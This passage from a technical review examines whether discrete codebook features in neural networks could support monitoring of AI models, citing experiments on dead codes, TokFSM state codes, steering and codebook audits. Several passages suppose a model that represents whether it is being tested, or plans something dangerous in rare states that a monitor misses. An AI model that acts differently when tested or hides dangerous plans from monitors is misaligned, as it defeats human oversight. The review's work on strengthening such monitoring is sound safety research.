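| Resets of dead codes | 22.2% | 1,466 | 4.1% | 1,710 |
| Matching codes to states | 100% | 15,539 | 100% | 93,265 |

At 16,384 codes, resets brought more codes into use than moving averages did, but perplexity was lower, so most of the extra codes were rarely used. In the last row, perplexity at 16,384 codes is 43 times as high as with standard training, yet the reconstruction loss is only 18% lower, at 0.0242 instead of 0.0294. Many of the additional codes presumably record fine differences between similar image patches.

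Resets can work much better than this table shows when researchers combine them with other measures. In *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026) started the codes at the hidden states of random training images and updated them with moving averages. They also moved any code selected fewer than two times in the last ten batches to an average of recent hidden states. In the one-dimensional example, a reset would move the dead code from 0 to somewhere among the current states. If it landed at 20, it would take over the first group, and the overloaded code could move from 25 to 30. In their experiments, resets reduced the reconstruction error, and perplexity rose.

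### Shorter codes and fixed grids

Another approach is to use shorter vectors. A codebook has to cover the region where hidden states occur, which is harder when each vector has many numbers. Reyhanian and Wiskott tried lengths from 8 to 128 and got the best reconstructions at 8 and the worst at 128. Quality dropped sharply below 8. But with resets and the other measures in place, length made little difference between 8 and 128 in their largest codebook.

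Some methods replace learned codes with a fixed grid. Finite scalar quantization (FSQ) shrinks the hidden state to a few numbers and rounds each to one of a few preset levels. Six numbers, three with eight levels and three with five, give 8³ × 5³ = 64,000 combinations. Lookup-free quantization (LFQ) allows only two levels per number, so 16 numbers give 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations. The encoder has to adapt to the grid, so no code needs updating to keep up with the encoder.

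The results below are for ImageNet with codebooks of about 65,000 codes. Zhu and colleagues reported every row except the last, which comes from *NSVQ*.

| Method | Numbers per code | Share in use | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 128 | 1.4% | 3.74 |
| Moving averages | 128 | 4.5% | 3.23 |
| Normalised codes, long | 128 | 1.4% | 5.33 |
| Normalised codes, short | 8 | 100% | 2.63 |
| FSQ | 6 | 100% | 2.80 |
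| LFQ | 16 | 100% | 2.88 |
| SimVQ | 128 | 100% | 2.24 |
| NSVQ | 128 | 100% | 2.10 |

Lu and colleagues list a worse figure for SimVQ, 2.39, so the size of NSVQ's lead is uncertain. Either way, dead codes now look like a largely solved engineering problem in image compression. Methods that use 100% of their codes still differ in how well they rebuild images, so the share of codes in use is a poor guide to which method preserves the most information.

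### Full use with only a few directions

A codebook can have every code in use and still miss most of what varies in the hidden states. *Continuous First, Discrete Later* (Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues, 2026) found that in a speech model with all 4,096 codes in use, 4 out of 512 independent directions accounted for 99% of the variance.

They explain this with a simplified linear model. An autoencoder learns the directions with the most variance first. A codebook of C codes carries at most log₂ C bits, and the best way to reduce average squared error is to spend them on the directions with the most variance. For a budget of R bits, there is a threshold D such that

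Σ ½ log₂(λⱼ / D) = R,

where the sum covers only the directions whose variance λⱼ exceeds D. The other directions get no bits.

For example, take a codebook of four codes, which carries 2 bits, and two directions with variances of 64 and 1. The threshold is 4, since ½ log₂(64 / 4) = 2. The second direction falls below it, so the codes carry nothing about it. In the model, the encoder then permanently stops developing that direction. But if the encoder raises the second variance to 16 before the codebook is added, the threshold becomes 8. Both directions then survive, with 1.5 bits going to the first and 0.5 to the second.

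The remedy follows from this. Zhao and colleagues train the network without a codebook first and add one later. Łańcucki and colleagues had already delayed quantization in 2020 to make training more stable. On a set of 20,000 images with 16,384 codes, Zhao and colleagues found:

| Training | Share in use | Directions | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.0% | 2 | 81.0 |
| With k-means start and resets | 99.9% | 3 | 69.7 |
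| With 40,000 steps before quantization as well | 99.8% | 17 | 50.6 |

Resets brought nearly every code into use but packed them into almost the same narrow space. The warm-up then added 14 directions, while the share of codes in use stayed the same. More directions don't always help. In the speech model with 4,096 codes, the warm-up raised the number of directions from 4 to 11 without improving the sound, probably because so few codes can already cover four directions well.

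This failure is more worrying for oversight than dead codes are. A model could easily represent whether it is being tested along a direction with little variance, and a codebook might drop that direction while every usage figure looks normal. With an attached codebook, the network could still act on the dropped information.

These problems may be milder in the language models of Tamkin and colleagues, who add codebooks to a network that has already learned its hidden states. This resembles a long warm-up, and with k = 8 each state trains eight codes instead of one. But experiments on image and speech compressors cannot show how many directions such a language model keeps.

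### Why high use does not imply separation

Dead codes can be harmless. In one of Fang and colleagues' disc experiments, the codes were spread over a wider area than the states. Only 45.3% were in use, but the error, measured as the average squared distance from state to code, was 0.08. When the codes were bunched inside the area of the states, 93.3% were in use and the error was 0.36. The second codebook would look healthier on a usage report, even though it represents the states worse.

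The same thing can happen in trained models. Fang and colleagues fitted different codebooks of 4,096 codes to identical hidden states from an image model. Standard training used 38.2% of the codes, with an error of 0.305. Training with moving averages used 99.9% and had higher perplexity, but the error was higher, at 0.321, and the rebuilt images were worse.

A monitor also needs more than low average error, because the average can be low even when rare states are represented badly. Suppose that, of the two groups at 20 and 30, the second makes up only one state in a thousand. If they share a code, it settles at 20.01. The average squared error is 0.1, compared with 25 when the groups were equally common, yet the rare state is still almost 10 units from its code, and both states get the same entry in the log. If the rare state is the one in which the model is planning something dangerous,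 the monitor has lost a distinction it especially needs, and training is unlikely to restore it because doing so would barely reduce the average error.

Perplexity is a poor guide here as well. Giving the rare state its own code would solve the monitor's problem, but the perplexity would be only 1.008, which looks like almost total collapse. Splitting the common state into two equally frequent codes would raise it to about 2 without helping the monitor detect the rare one. Resets could make the problem worse. Reyhanian and Wiskott's rule moves a code that appears only once in ten batches to an average of recent hidden states, most of which will be common ones. To keep codes for rare states, a developer would have to exempt those codes from resets or include many more examples of those states in training.

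Labels can also go out of date. In the *NSVQ* learning-rate experiment, the share of codes in use stayed nearly constant with the protective measures, but more states switched codes between checkpoints as the encoder changed faster. If a developer continues training after reviewers have labelled the codes, the labels may no longer fit even though the usage report looks the same.

All the reconstruction studies train codes to preserve whatever helps rebuild a picture or a sound, but a different purpose can require different details. *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (Yazgan, Mueller and Zoellner, 2026) studies vehicles that send each other compressed maps of their surroundings. The system uses a codebook of 64 codes to encode a coarse version of the whole map and add detail in selected places. The researchers kept the trained model and the message size fixed, at just under 2 kilobytes, and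 changed only how the system chose those places. Average precision at detecting objects, where 1 is perfect, was 0.573 when it chose at random and 0.604 when it used a learned estimate of what would help detection. The gain is small, but it came entirely from using the same number of bytes to send details that were more useful for detection. A codebook meant for oversight would similarly need training or testing on the distinctions a monitor has to make.

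## An experiment in which the hidden states are known

Nobody has a list of the states that matter inside a language model, so nobody can check directly whether its codes distinguish them. In a 2024 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Tamkin and colleagues trained small networks on text generated by an artificial machine. They knew the machine's state at every point in the text, so they could compare the codes with the actual states.

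### A machine with a hundred states

The machine has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state has ten randomly chosen successors, and the machine moves to each of them with equal probability. The researchers recorded runs of up to 64 steps and wrote each state as two separate digits, so the run 18, 00, 39 became the tokens 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. They named the dataset TokFSM, where FSM stands for finite state machine.

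The machine's next move depends only on its current state, so a network that predicts the text has few situations to distinguish. After the second digit of a state, the prediction depends only on which of the 100 states the two digits form. After the first digit, it depends on the previous state and the new digit, which together narrow down the successors, and 686 such combinations can occur in this machine. Apart from the start of a text, the network therefore has to distinguish at most 786 situations.

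The network is a transformer with four layers, each with four attention heads and an MLP block, and a residual stream of 128 numbers. Tamkin and colleagues trained several versions and looked most closely at one with a codebook on every head and every MLP block. Each codebook has 10,000 codes and k = 1, so the log has 20 entries per digit. Everything a layer adds to the residual stream comes from a recorded code, so this model has path coverage. In the same researchers' language models, raw MLP outputs leave a gap in that coverage. Separation and meaning remain to be tested.

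### Dead codes, harmless and otherwise

The researchers ran the trained model on 10,240 test sequences, or about 1.3 million digits, and counted the codes that appeared at least once:

| Layer | Codes in use, attention heads | Codes in use, MLP block |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 to 49 | 11 |
| Second | 293 to 657 | 1,027 |
| Third | 1,103 to 3,071 | 943 |
| Fourth | 282 to 1,233 | 247 |

Altogether, 13,855 of the 200,000 codes were in use, or 7%.

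The first MLP block probably lost no information, although its codebook appears to have collapsed the most. In this architecture, the heads and the MLP block of a layer read the residual stream at the same time, so the first MLP block receives only the embedding of the current digit. Ten codes are enough to tell ten digits apart, and the researchers found a code there for each digit, which left nothing for the thousands of dead codes to represent.

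The fourth MLP block is more worrying. It has 247 live codes for 786 situations, so some situations must share a code. Training merged these situations even though the codebook had 9,753 idle codes that could have kept them apart.

Some heads instead split a single situation across several codes. One in the third layer used 3,071 codes, almost four times the number of situations, so some of its codes must record history that no longer affects what the machine does next. In one published example, a code from a head in the second layer fires on digits following state 44. This splitting hides nothing from a monitor, but it gives reviewers more codes to label than there are states to find.

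Dead codes may even help during training. Tamkin and colleagues found that starting with more codes than the model needed gave better accuracy than starting with fewer, possibly because a larger codebook is more likely to have a code near each group of states. If so, developers should start with extra codes and could delete the dead ones after training. Deleting them would also prevent an unlabelled code from first appearing after deployment, but the unfamiliar state that would have triggered it would then receive a familiar code.

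### How well codes identify states

In the last three MLP blocks, the researchers found codes that fire on the second digit of one particular state. For example, code 2543 in the third block fires on the 0 of state 40. Other codes fire on a particular digit after a particular state. Each MLP block has only 128 neurons, too few to give each of the 786 situations its own neuron, so the network has to spread them across many neurons. This spreading, called superposition, makes single neurons hard to interpret. Codes largely avoid the problem here. Tamkin and colleagues report on the Stanford AI Lab blog that almost every state got a separate code.

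They measured this by treating each state code as a detector and computing its precision. For a detector of state 42, precision is the share of its alarms that occur when the machine is in state 42. The state codes averaged 97.1% precision. For comparison, the researchers picked the best neuron for each state and set its threshold so that it caught the same share of true cases as the code. These neurons averaged 70.5%.

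The difference is large, but precision measures only false alarms. A code that fired on half of the visits to state 42 and at no other time would have 100% precision. A monitor watching for a dangerous state also needs high recall, which is the share of true cases that the code catches.

TokFSM also makes separation easy, because the last two digits spell out the state. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tested what happens when states are harder to see. He trained small transformers on text from machines with four hidden states, whose symbols revealed the state clearly, moderately or barely. He then sorted each network's activations into four clusters, which works like an attached codebook with four codes. Finally, he compared the moves between clusters with the machine's true transition probabilities, using an error measure on which 0 is perfect:

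| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

When the states were easy to see, an untrained network did about as well as a trained one, so there was little evidence that training had produced the match. When they were hard to see, the clusters were no better than random labels. A codebook that shapes the network during training might do better than clusters fitted afterwards. Still, TokFSM is easier than even the first row, because two digits identify its state with certainty. Whether a language model treats its task as a test is rarely written out in the input, so the 97.1% is probably a poor guide to how well codes would separate such states.

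Even in this simple setting, where every state of the machine was known, Tamkin and colleagues could not interpret every code. Some codes fire in no discernible pattern. Others have a clear pattern but no obvious use, such as codes that fire on all states beginning with 5, though those states have nothing else in common. The researchers suggest that later layers may combine such codes to identify a state, or that the codes may be left over from training.

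### When different states share a code

The researchers call a code pure if it fires for only one state, or for only one combination of a state and the digit after it. Purity was very high in early layers and fell in later ones. Combinations that shared a code tended to have much more similar next-digit probabilities than random pairs did. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that later layers shift from identifying the state to predicting the next digit, for which some differences between states don't matter.

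As the discussion of counting arguments explained, merging is harmless only if the merged states also agree on everything that comes later. The rules of the machine make this easy to check. Suppose that each of these three combinations leaves only one possible next state:

| State | Digit after it | Next state | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 59 | 9 |
| 88 | 5 | 59 | 9 |
| 18 | 2 | 29 | 9 |

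The next digit is certain to be 9 in all three cases. Merging the first two is harmless because the machine ends up in state 59 either way, so its future is the same. Merging either of them with the third hides a difference, because the third ends up in state 29, which has different successors.

Such cases should be common. With randomly chosen successors, roughly 400 of the 686 combinations leave only one possible next state, and ten codes would be enough to predict the next digit in all of them. Two complete states, however, have the same future only if they have the same ten successors, which almost never happens by chance. Any code that covers two complete states therefore loses information about what the machine will do later.

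States that share a code also only tend to have similar predictions. Code 2527 in the second MLP block fires when the digits 4, 8 and 9 appear in a row, regardless of where one state ends and the next begins. In the run 04, 89, the machine has just reached state 89, while in the run 48, 90, the text is halfway through state 90. In the published examples, the next digit is 8 in the first case and 0 in the second, so this code groups situations that differ even in the short term.

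An experiment at Google DeepMind measured how much harm merging can do. Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, simulated an agent walking at random through a room with 300 positions but only four sights. They trained a transformer to predict what the agent would see next, with a codebook of 1,000 codes between the transformer and its prediction. They drew a map with the codes as places and the observed moves between codes as connections. A route-finding program used the map to look for a shorter way between two places the agent had visited.

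| What the codes had to predict | Next sight predicted correctly | Shorter valid route found |
|---|---|---|
| The next sight | 98.94% | 6.6% |
| The next three sights | 99.06% | 99.55% |

With one-step training, the codes merged positions that had identical neighbours, and the map contained shortcuts that didn't exist in the room. Prediction accuracy barely reflected these errors. As in the fourth MLP block of the TokFSM model, the codebook was large enough to keep the positions separate, with more than three codes for each. The result agrees with the Manhattan route tests and suggests a remedy, which is to train codes to predict several steps ahead.

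Networks without codebooks show a similar tendency. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of sequence model on the board game Othello and then adapted them to small new tasks. All five treated different boards more alike when those boards allowed the same next moves. Models whose predictions followed the true board more closely also did better on new tasks, such as judging which player had more tiles. So next-token training can blur distinctions that matter for other uses of the model, arguably including monitoring for rare dangerous behaviour.

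### Swapping codes to test their effect

A code can match a state closely even if the network hardly uses that code. To test whether the codes affect the network's predictions, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active codes with codes for a different state and recomputed the rest of the network. They did this for 500 random state transitions and measured how far the resulting predictions were from those for the new state.

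When the researchers swapped the state codes in the MLP blocks at the same time, the predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state. Swapping codes for a state plus a digit worked even better, making the predictions nearly identical to those for the target. Swapping the code in a single MLP block, or the codes in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect. The researchers conclude that the network stores the state mainly across several MLP blocks, so no single codebook holds all of it.

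One codebook can therefore indicate the state well without controlling what the network does. If one block's code indicated state 40 while the other blocks carried state 59, the network would probably base its prediction on state 59. A monitor would need to read several codebooks and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

A small effect from swapping codes also doesn't show that a codebook can be ignored safely. Swapping head codes changed little, but the network needed its heads to identify states because they bring in the first digit. A swap can also have little effect when the same information is stored elsewhere. Dedieu and colleagues trained a version of their model with four codebooks side by side and found that a simple classifier could predict the code in one from the codes in the others 85% of the time. If the codebooks had been independent, it would have been right 0.2%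 of the time.

The swaps are the best evidence in the study that codes affect the network's output, and few interpretability methods are tested against known answers. But the test covers state codes that the researchers had already identified, and it measures only the next digit. It provides little evidence about the codes without a discernible pattern, or about whether a swap changes everything the network would write afterwards.

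### The price of one code per state

The version with the readable state codes was also the least accurate. Tamkin and colleagues had each model generate sequences and measured how often it moved to a state that the machine's rules allow. A random guess would pick an allowed state 10% of the time.

| Codebooks on | k | Codes per codebook | Next digit correct | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
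| Nothing | – | – | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Heads only | 1 | 2,000 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 1 | 10,000 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 4 | 2,000 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 16 | 20,000 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 128 | 20,000 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

In the analysed model, more than a third of the transitions broke the rules, compared with about 3% without codebooks. Next-digit accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked nothing else would conclude that the codebooks did almost no harm. Accuracy is low for every model because the machine picks successors at random, so even a perfect predictor would get only about half of the digits right.

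Accuracy recovers as k rises, though the size of the codebooks changes too, so k may not explain all of the recovery. At k = 128, the log has 2,560 entries per digit instead of 20. A codebook that selects 128 of 20,000 codes can also pass on about 1,100 bits, more than twice the 512 bits in a head's raw output at 16-bit precision, so it no longer limits how much information a head can pass on. The precision and purity results come from the k = 1 model, so they don't show whether codes in the more accurate versions are equally readable. In those versions, a state might correspond to a combination of codes, none of which identifies it alone.

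The model also performed much worse when the network was not adapted to its codes. With codebooks on the heads only, it made 96.39% valid transitions when the researchers trained the whole network together with the codes. This fell to 58.48% when they froze the original network and trained only the codes, and to 43.44% when they trained the codes to resemble the frozen network's activations. Codes can therefore seem to summarize the activations reasonably well while omitting much of the information the network depends on.

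The heads-only model may only partly avoid the trade-off. It has one code per head, performs almost as well as the original and still has path coverage. But it leaves the MLP blocks unquantized, and the codes that identified states precisely and changed the predictions when swapped were in those blocks. A monitor could work out the state from the remaining codes and the current digit, but might not find a single code for it.

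## Inspecting codes: chosen examples and audits of whole codebooks

Ordinary text doesn't come with a list of its underlying states, so researchers have to work out what a language model's codes mean by reading the passages where they appear. One approach is to look for codes with a clear pattern and test those, which can establish that readable codes exist. Monitoring also requires knowing how much of the log is readable, which means grading every code or a random sample. Research on codebooks inside language models has mostly taken the first approach. The most direct example of the second is a study of an agent that plays a video game, and its results are much less encouraging.

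### Two language models with codebooks

Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to two pretrained language models, then further trained each model and its codes together. The smaller model has one layer and 21 million parameters, and they trained it on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by a language model. The larger is the 24-layer model with 410 million parameters, which they trained on the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103. The table shows the share of next tokens that each version predicted correctly. The first row shows models given the same further training without codebooks.

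| Codebooks on | k | TinyStories, 1 layer | WikiText-103, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 59.3% | 50.5% |
| Attention heads | 8 | 57.9% | 46.7% |
| Attention heads | 64 | – | 48.4% |
| MLP blocks | 100 | 59.5% | 42.5% |
| MLP blocks, each split into 16 pieces | 64 | – | 48.5% |

The researchers analysed the versions with k = 8 on the attention heads. With codebooks, the small model lost 1.4 percentage points and the large one lost 3.8. The large model may have lost more because it has many more codebooks in sequence, but two models trained on different text are too few to show a trend.

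### Codes chosen for their clear patterns

In the larger model, one code appears on the names of months after a preposition, another on names beginning with B, and another on units of area such as square miles. The paper lists five such codes for this model and five for the smaller one, and a website shows more. The larger model has up to 3.84 million codes. If only one in a hundred were readable, that would still be up to 38,400, so it would be easy to find five good examples. The examples are therefore compatible with almost any share of readable codes.

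Even a code with a clear theme can appear on unexpected words. In the published examples, the TinyStories code for fighting appears on "quarrel loudly" in one story, but in another it appears on "the" in the phrase "fighting over the thread". Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information at nearby tokens and uses attention to retrieve it later. A monitor searching for this code would need to check whole passages, because the code may be absent from "quarrel" but present on "the" beside it.

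The researchers also compared codes with neurons. They collected codes that seemed to have simple patterns and wrote a regular expression, a formula for matching text, for each one. The expression for years beginning with 2, for example, matches a 2 followed by three more digits. They treated the matches as the correct answers and, as in the TokFSM experiment, compared each code's precision with that of the best neuron at the same recall. The codes' average precision was over 30% higher.

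Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge two problems with this comparison. The formulas miss some true cases, such as unusual spellings of country names, so they probably make both codes and neurons look less precise than they are. The researchers also wrote the formulas for codes that already made sense to them, which may favour the codes. They argue that searching every neuron for the best competitor partly makes up for this. That search gives the neurons many chances to match a pattern, but the patterns were all chosen because a code fitted them.

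A fairer comparison would start with a list of patterns drawn up before anyone looked at the codes. It would also be more useful for oversight, because it would show how many of those patterns have a code.

### Steering the model towards a topic

To test whether codes affect what the model writes, the researchers looked for codes that were active on more than half of the tokens in some passage. They hand-picked the ones that also appeared often in other passages on the same topic. They then switched on these topic codes at every token of both the prompt and the generated text.

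They did this in two ways. In the milder version, each topic code replaced one of the eight selected codes in its codebook, the one least similar to the activation. In the stronger version, eight copies of a topic code replaced all eight. A list of words then determined whether a generated text mentioned the topic. The results for the larger model were:

| Topic | No steering | Replacing the weakest codes | Replacing all eight codes |
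|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% |
| Video games | 2.5% | 55% | 75% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90% |
| Songs | 20% | 32.5% | 85% |

In the TinyStories model, where only the milder version was used, mentions of fire rose from 2.5% to 100% and mentions of dragons from 2.5% to 65%.

All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 texts per condition. The word lists are crude. The list for video games, for example, contains only "game", which could easily appear in a text about football. But the figures without steering were low using the same lists, so crude lists cannot explain increases this large.

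The milder version is the more impressive result for football, although its percentage is lower. Changing 18 of the 3,072 entries logged for each token, or 0.6%, raised the share of texts about football sixfold. The stronger version puts the network in a state it never reaches by itself, because a codebook cannot normally add the same code eight times and instead adds eight different ones. Its results show how strongly a code can affect the model, but they are a poor guide to what the code does in normal use.

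Both versions test whether switching a code on produces the topic. A monitor that takes the absence of football codes as evidence that the model isn't writing about football relies on the converse, that the topic does not occur without the codes. To test that, researchers would have to switch the codes off in passages about football and see whether the model stopped writing about it. Tamkin and colleagues did not report such a test for their language models. This matters for oversight because a model might represent a dangerous plan in several ways, and a code that can trigger the plan may be only one of them.

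### Two numbers the chosen examples cannot supply

Neither the paper nor the blog post reports what share of the codes people can interpret. Tamkin and colleagues say that most codes in their single-layer models were interpretable, but on the Stanford AI Lab blog they describe many of the larger model's codes as "uninterpretable at a glance" and leave open whether more human effort would help. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which proposes another way to make language models more interpretable, notes that the evidence for codebook features is mainly qualitative.

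The second missing number is the share of the model's behaviour that the readable codes explain. This could differ greatly from the share of codes that are readable, because the network uses its codes unequally. In a TinyStories model, a few codes appeared extremely often and most hardly at all, much like words in a language. If the common codes are readable, reviewers could understand most of the log by labelling a small part of the codebook, but otherwise most of the log would stay obscure even if most codes had labels.

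Overloaded codes complicate both numbers, because a reviewer who has seen only one of a code's meanings would count it as readable. Tamkin and colleagues suggest larger codebooks or a k that varies with the input as remedies, but are not sure that either would work.

A random sample of 400 codes would be enough to estimate the first number, the share of codes that are readable, to within about five percentage points, however large the codebook is. A sample is much less useful for ruling out rare codes. If none of the 400 had anything to do with deception, up to about 0.75% of all codes still could, which in the larger model would be as many as 28,800 codes.

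### An audit of a game-playing agent

Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024), in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, examined the whole codebook of IRIS, an agent that learns to predict how its environment will change. The agent played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. IRIS encodes each image of the game as a set of codes from a codebook of 512. A decoder rebuilds the image from these codes, and a transformer uses them to predict what will happen next.

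The researchers trained the agent until it stopped improving, then recorded 714 episodes of play, or 127,434 steps. For each code the agent used, they produced a heatmap with Grad-CAM, a method that estimates how much each part of an image matters to a chosen part of a network. They then cut out the high-scoring regions. If a code stands for water, its cut-outs should mostly show water.

The researchers dropped the 90% of heatmaps that were completely empty, which left 205,231 heatmaps for 477 of the 512 codes. They used ResNet50, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, to turn each cut-out into a vector. They then scored each code by the average cosine similarity between its cut-outs' vectors and the mean of those vectors, and scored randomly chosen cut-outs the same way as a baseline.

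Most codes scored barely higher than the baseline. A few were clearly better, including codes for stone, grass and water, but these had exceptions. The researchers also looked at the cut-outs. To avoid picking flattering examples, they chose which codes to display by how often they occurred, from the most common to the median. One common code consistently marked the numbers in the player's inventory, while two less common ones had no clear focus. The researchers report that random cut-outs from most of the codebook looked similarly mixed.

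Codebook collapse doesn't explain this, because the agent did not rely on just a few codes. The most common one accounted for just over 1% of occurrences. Eaton and colleagues suggest that the cause is training, in which the codes are optimized to reconstruct the whole image together. Every vector the encoder produces can include information from the entire image, so training doesn't require one code for water and another for grass.

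### Objections to the audit

The empty heatmaps are the most serious weakness, because the audit can't show what the codes were doing in nine out of ten cases. Grad-CAM normally keeps only positive influences, so an empty map doesn't prove that a code had no effect on the image. The codes may be more or less consistent in those cases, so the remaining tenth may not be typical.

ResNet50 is also imperfect for this task because it was trained on photographs, while Crafter's images are small, blocky drawings. It may barely distinguish one cut-out from another, which would bring the scores of good and bad codes closer together than they should be. But some codes still scored clearly higher than others, and the researchers' own inspection agreed with the overall result, so the choice of network probably doesn't fully explain that result.

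The test could also miss some kinds of meaning. If a code for danger marked a zombie in one image and lava in another, its cut-outs would look inconsistent. The heatmaps for a single code also tended to cover the same region of the screen, especially for common codes, so some codes may relate more to screen position than to an object.

Codes might also have a clear meaning only in combination. Eaton and colleagues looked for pairs of codes that often appeared together, and the cut-outs for the two pairs with the highest rates were extremely consistent. However, the top pair appeared together in only one episode, in which successive images look much alike, and each of the two pairs occurred in only about 0.1% of the images. The researchers doubt that, without a great deal of further analysis, all the readable codes and pairs together would cover even 10% of what the agent sees.

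If meaning does lie in combinations, the codes are more informative than the audit suggests, but they are also harder to monitor. A codebook of 512 codes has 130,816 possible pairs, one of 10,000 has about 50 million, and larger combinations are far more numerous. A monitor could not practically read them one at a time, so it would need some way to find the few that matter.

The audit is good evidence that making a network's states discrete is not enough to make them readable, but weak evidence about how many of a language model's codes are readable. IRIS learned its codes by rebuilding images, whereas Tamkin and colleagues trained theirs mainly to predict text, which may produce more readable codes. Their language-model results cannot show whether it does, because they come from chosen examples.

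### Are on-or-off features easier to read?

The main argument for codebooks in language models is that a code is either on or off, so weak activations cannot carry hidden information. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested this idea on a random sample of features in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*. They attached tools closely related to sparse autoencoders to frozen SmolLM2 language models with 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. In one version, they forced every feature to be exactly 0 or 1, which makes it work much like an attached codebook that selects k codes at a time.

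Most of their results come from transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input. The transcoders they used also have a direct linear path from input to output that skips the features. This path is a bypass, so even perfectly readable features would leave part of the prediction unrecorded.

For the scoring, they drew 100 features at random from each of four layers. A language model, Llama 3.1, read 40 passages in which a feature was active and wrote an explanation of it. It then used the explanation to sort 100 new passages, half of them with the feature active. In the "detection" task, it had to decide whether the feature was active anywhere in a passage. In the "fuzzing" task, it had to decide whether the feature was active on a highlighted word. Both tasks use the F1 score, which counts false alarms and missed cases:

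F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + missed cases).

A perfect explanation scores 1. Answering "yes" to all 100 passages would give 50 true positives and 50 false positives, for an F1 of 0.67, so a score near 0.67 is not impressive.

The researchers averaged the scores in two ways, once with every feature counting equally and once with each feature weighted by how often it is active. For example, if 99 features each appear on 1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one appears on 50% of tokens and scores 0.3, the plain average is 0.89 but the weighted average is 0.70. The plain average is the better guide to how many labels are reliable, and the weighted average is the better guide to how much of the log the labels explain.

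On the smaller language model, the on-or-off features did as well as continuous ones or better when every feature counted equally. When the researchers weighted the scores by use, the on-or-off features were often worse. On the larger language model, they came out ahead on every measure:

| Score on the 1.7-billion-parameter model | On-or-off features | Continuous features |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, every feature equal | 0.880 | 0.779 |
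| Detection, every feature equal | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by use | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted by use | 0.702 | 0.670 |

These figures come from one training run, while the researchers trained each version for the smaller model three times. The disadvantage may shrink in larger models, or this run may have done well by chance. Even in this run, the on-or-off features score lower when weighted by use, so the common ones are still harder to explain than average.

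### Where the hidden information may have gone

The very common features explain much of the difference between the two averages. In one layer of the smaller model, the most common on-or-off feature was active on more than half of all tokens, whereas no continuous feature was active on more than 10%. The researchers could find no meaning in one example of these features, and very common features tended to score badly.

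Quirke and colleagues suggest that the information continuous features carry in their weak activations has moved into these common features. Elhage and colleagues seem to have had a similar problem when they changed the MLP blocks to suppress weak activations, because the rescaling step brought many of them back. Quirke and colleagues suspect that no method can fully divide a network's activations into features with a single meaning, though they say they cannot prove it. Overall, they judge on-or-off features unfavorably. These features also reproduced the network's activations less accurately than continuous ones did, and damaged the language model's predictions more when put into it.

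The explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has traced particular information from weak activations to common features. It also may not apply to built-in codebooks. Quirke and colleagues had to describe a network that already used continuous values, while a network with a built-in codebook can adapt to its codes during training. Still, the TinyStories codebook also has a few extremely common codes, and nobody has published a score for how readable they are, so an auditor should probably start with them.

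In one experiment, researchers sorted features by their fuzzing score and divided them into groups that were active about equally often in total. They then switched off one group at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Two groups with very high scores mattered most, but nearly all the others mattered about equally, whatever their score. A monitor therefore can't assume that hard-to-read features are unimportant.

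The other result is a case where the scoring failed. One feature, explained as "the verb 'search' or its variants", had perfect scores on both tasks. On closer reading, the researchers found it inactive on several uses of such words. In one passage, it was active on "Search" in one book title but not in another. The scoring missed this because the passages without the feature were chosen at random, and few random passages mention searching. A test meant for oversight should include many passages in which the labelled concept is present but the code is absent. For a code labelled "deception", these would be the cases of deception that a monitor relying on the code would miss.

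### Audits in language models since 2025

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have graded a whole built-in codebook in a language model, or a random sample of its codes. In the closest study, Garg and colleagues audited an attached codebook, examining every code that received at least five tokens. Their texts had labels, such as positive or negative for film reviews. For each code, they calculated the share of its tokens that came from texts with the most common label. This share averaged between 0.60 and 0.76 in tasks with two labels, compared with about 0.50 for random assignment. In tasks with four labels, it averaged between 0.35 and 0.47, compared with 0.25.

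The codes therefore carry some information about the labels. In one model, the word "entertainment" received one code in a negative review and another in a positive one. But how well a code matches a label doesn't show whether it has a clear meaning. A code for commas, for example, could have a clear meaning but no connection with either label. Some codes scored 1.0, but a rare code can reach that score just because each token takes the label of its whole text. A code that appears five times in a single review and nowhere else scores 1.0 automatically.

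A whole codebook is easier to grade when experts already have a list of what its codes should represent. *AtomDisc* (2025) describes a codebook for the atoms in molecules and measures how much its codes reveal about functional groups, the groups of atoms that chemists use to classify molecules. Doubling the codebook from 512 to 1,024 codes increased this information by only 4.6%, while the share of codes in use fell from 91.2% to 86.5%. Nobody has a comparable list for language models, and a list for dangerous plans would be especially hard to write.

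Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) ran automated tests on a related kind of built-in layer in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. They trained language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters in which every MLP block receives only a small selection of features from a very large fixed list. These features have a strength and a sign, so the layer is not a codebook. Positive and negative values of the same feature usually had unrelated meanings, so the researchers had to count them as two features. Codes that are only on or off avoid this kind of overloading.

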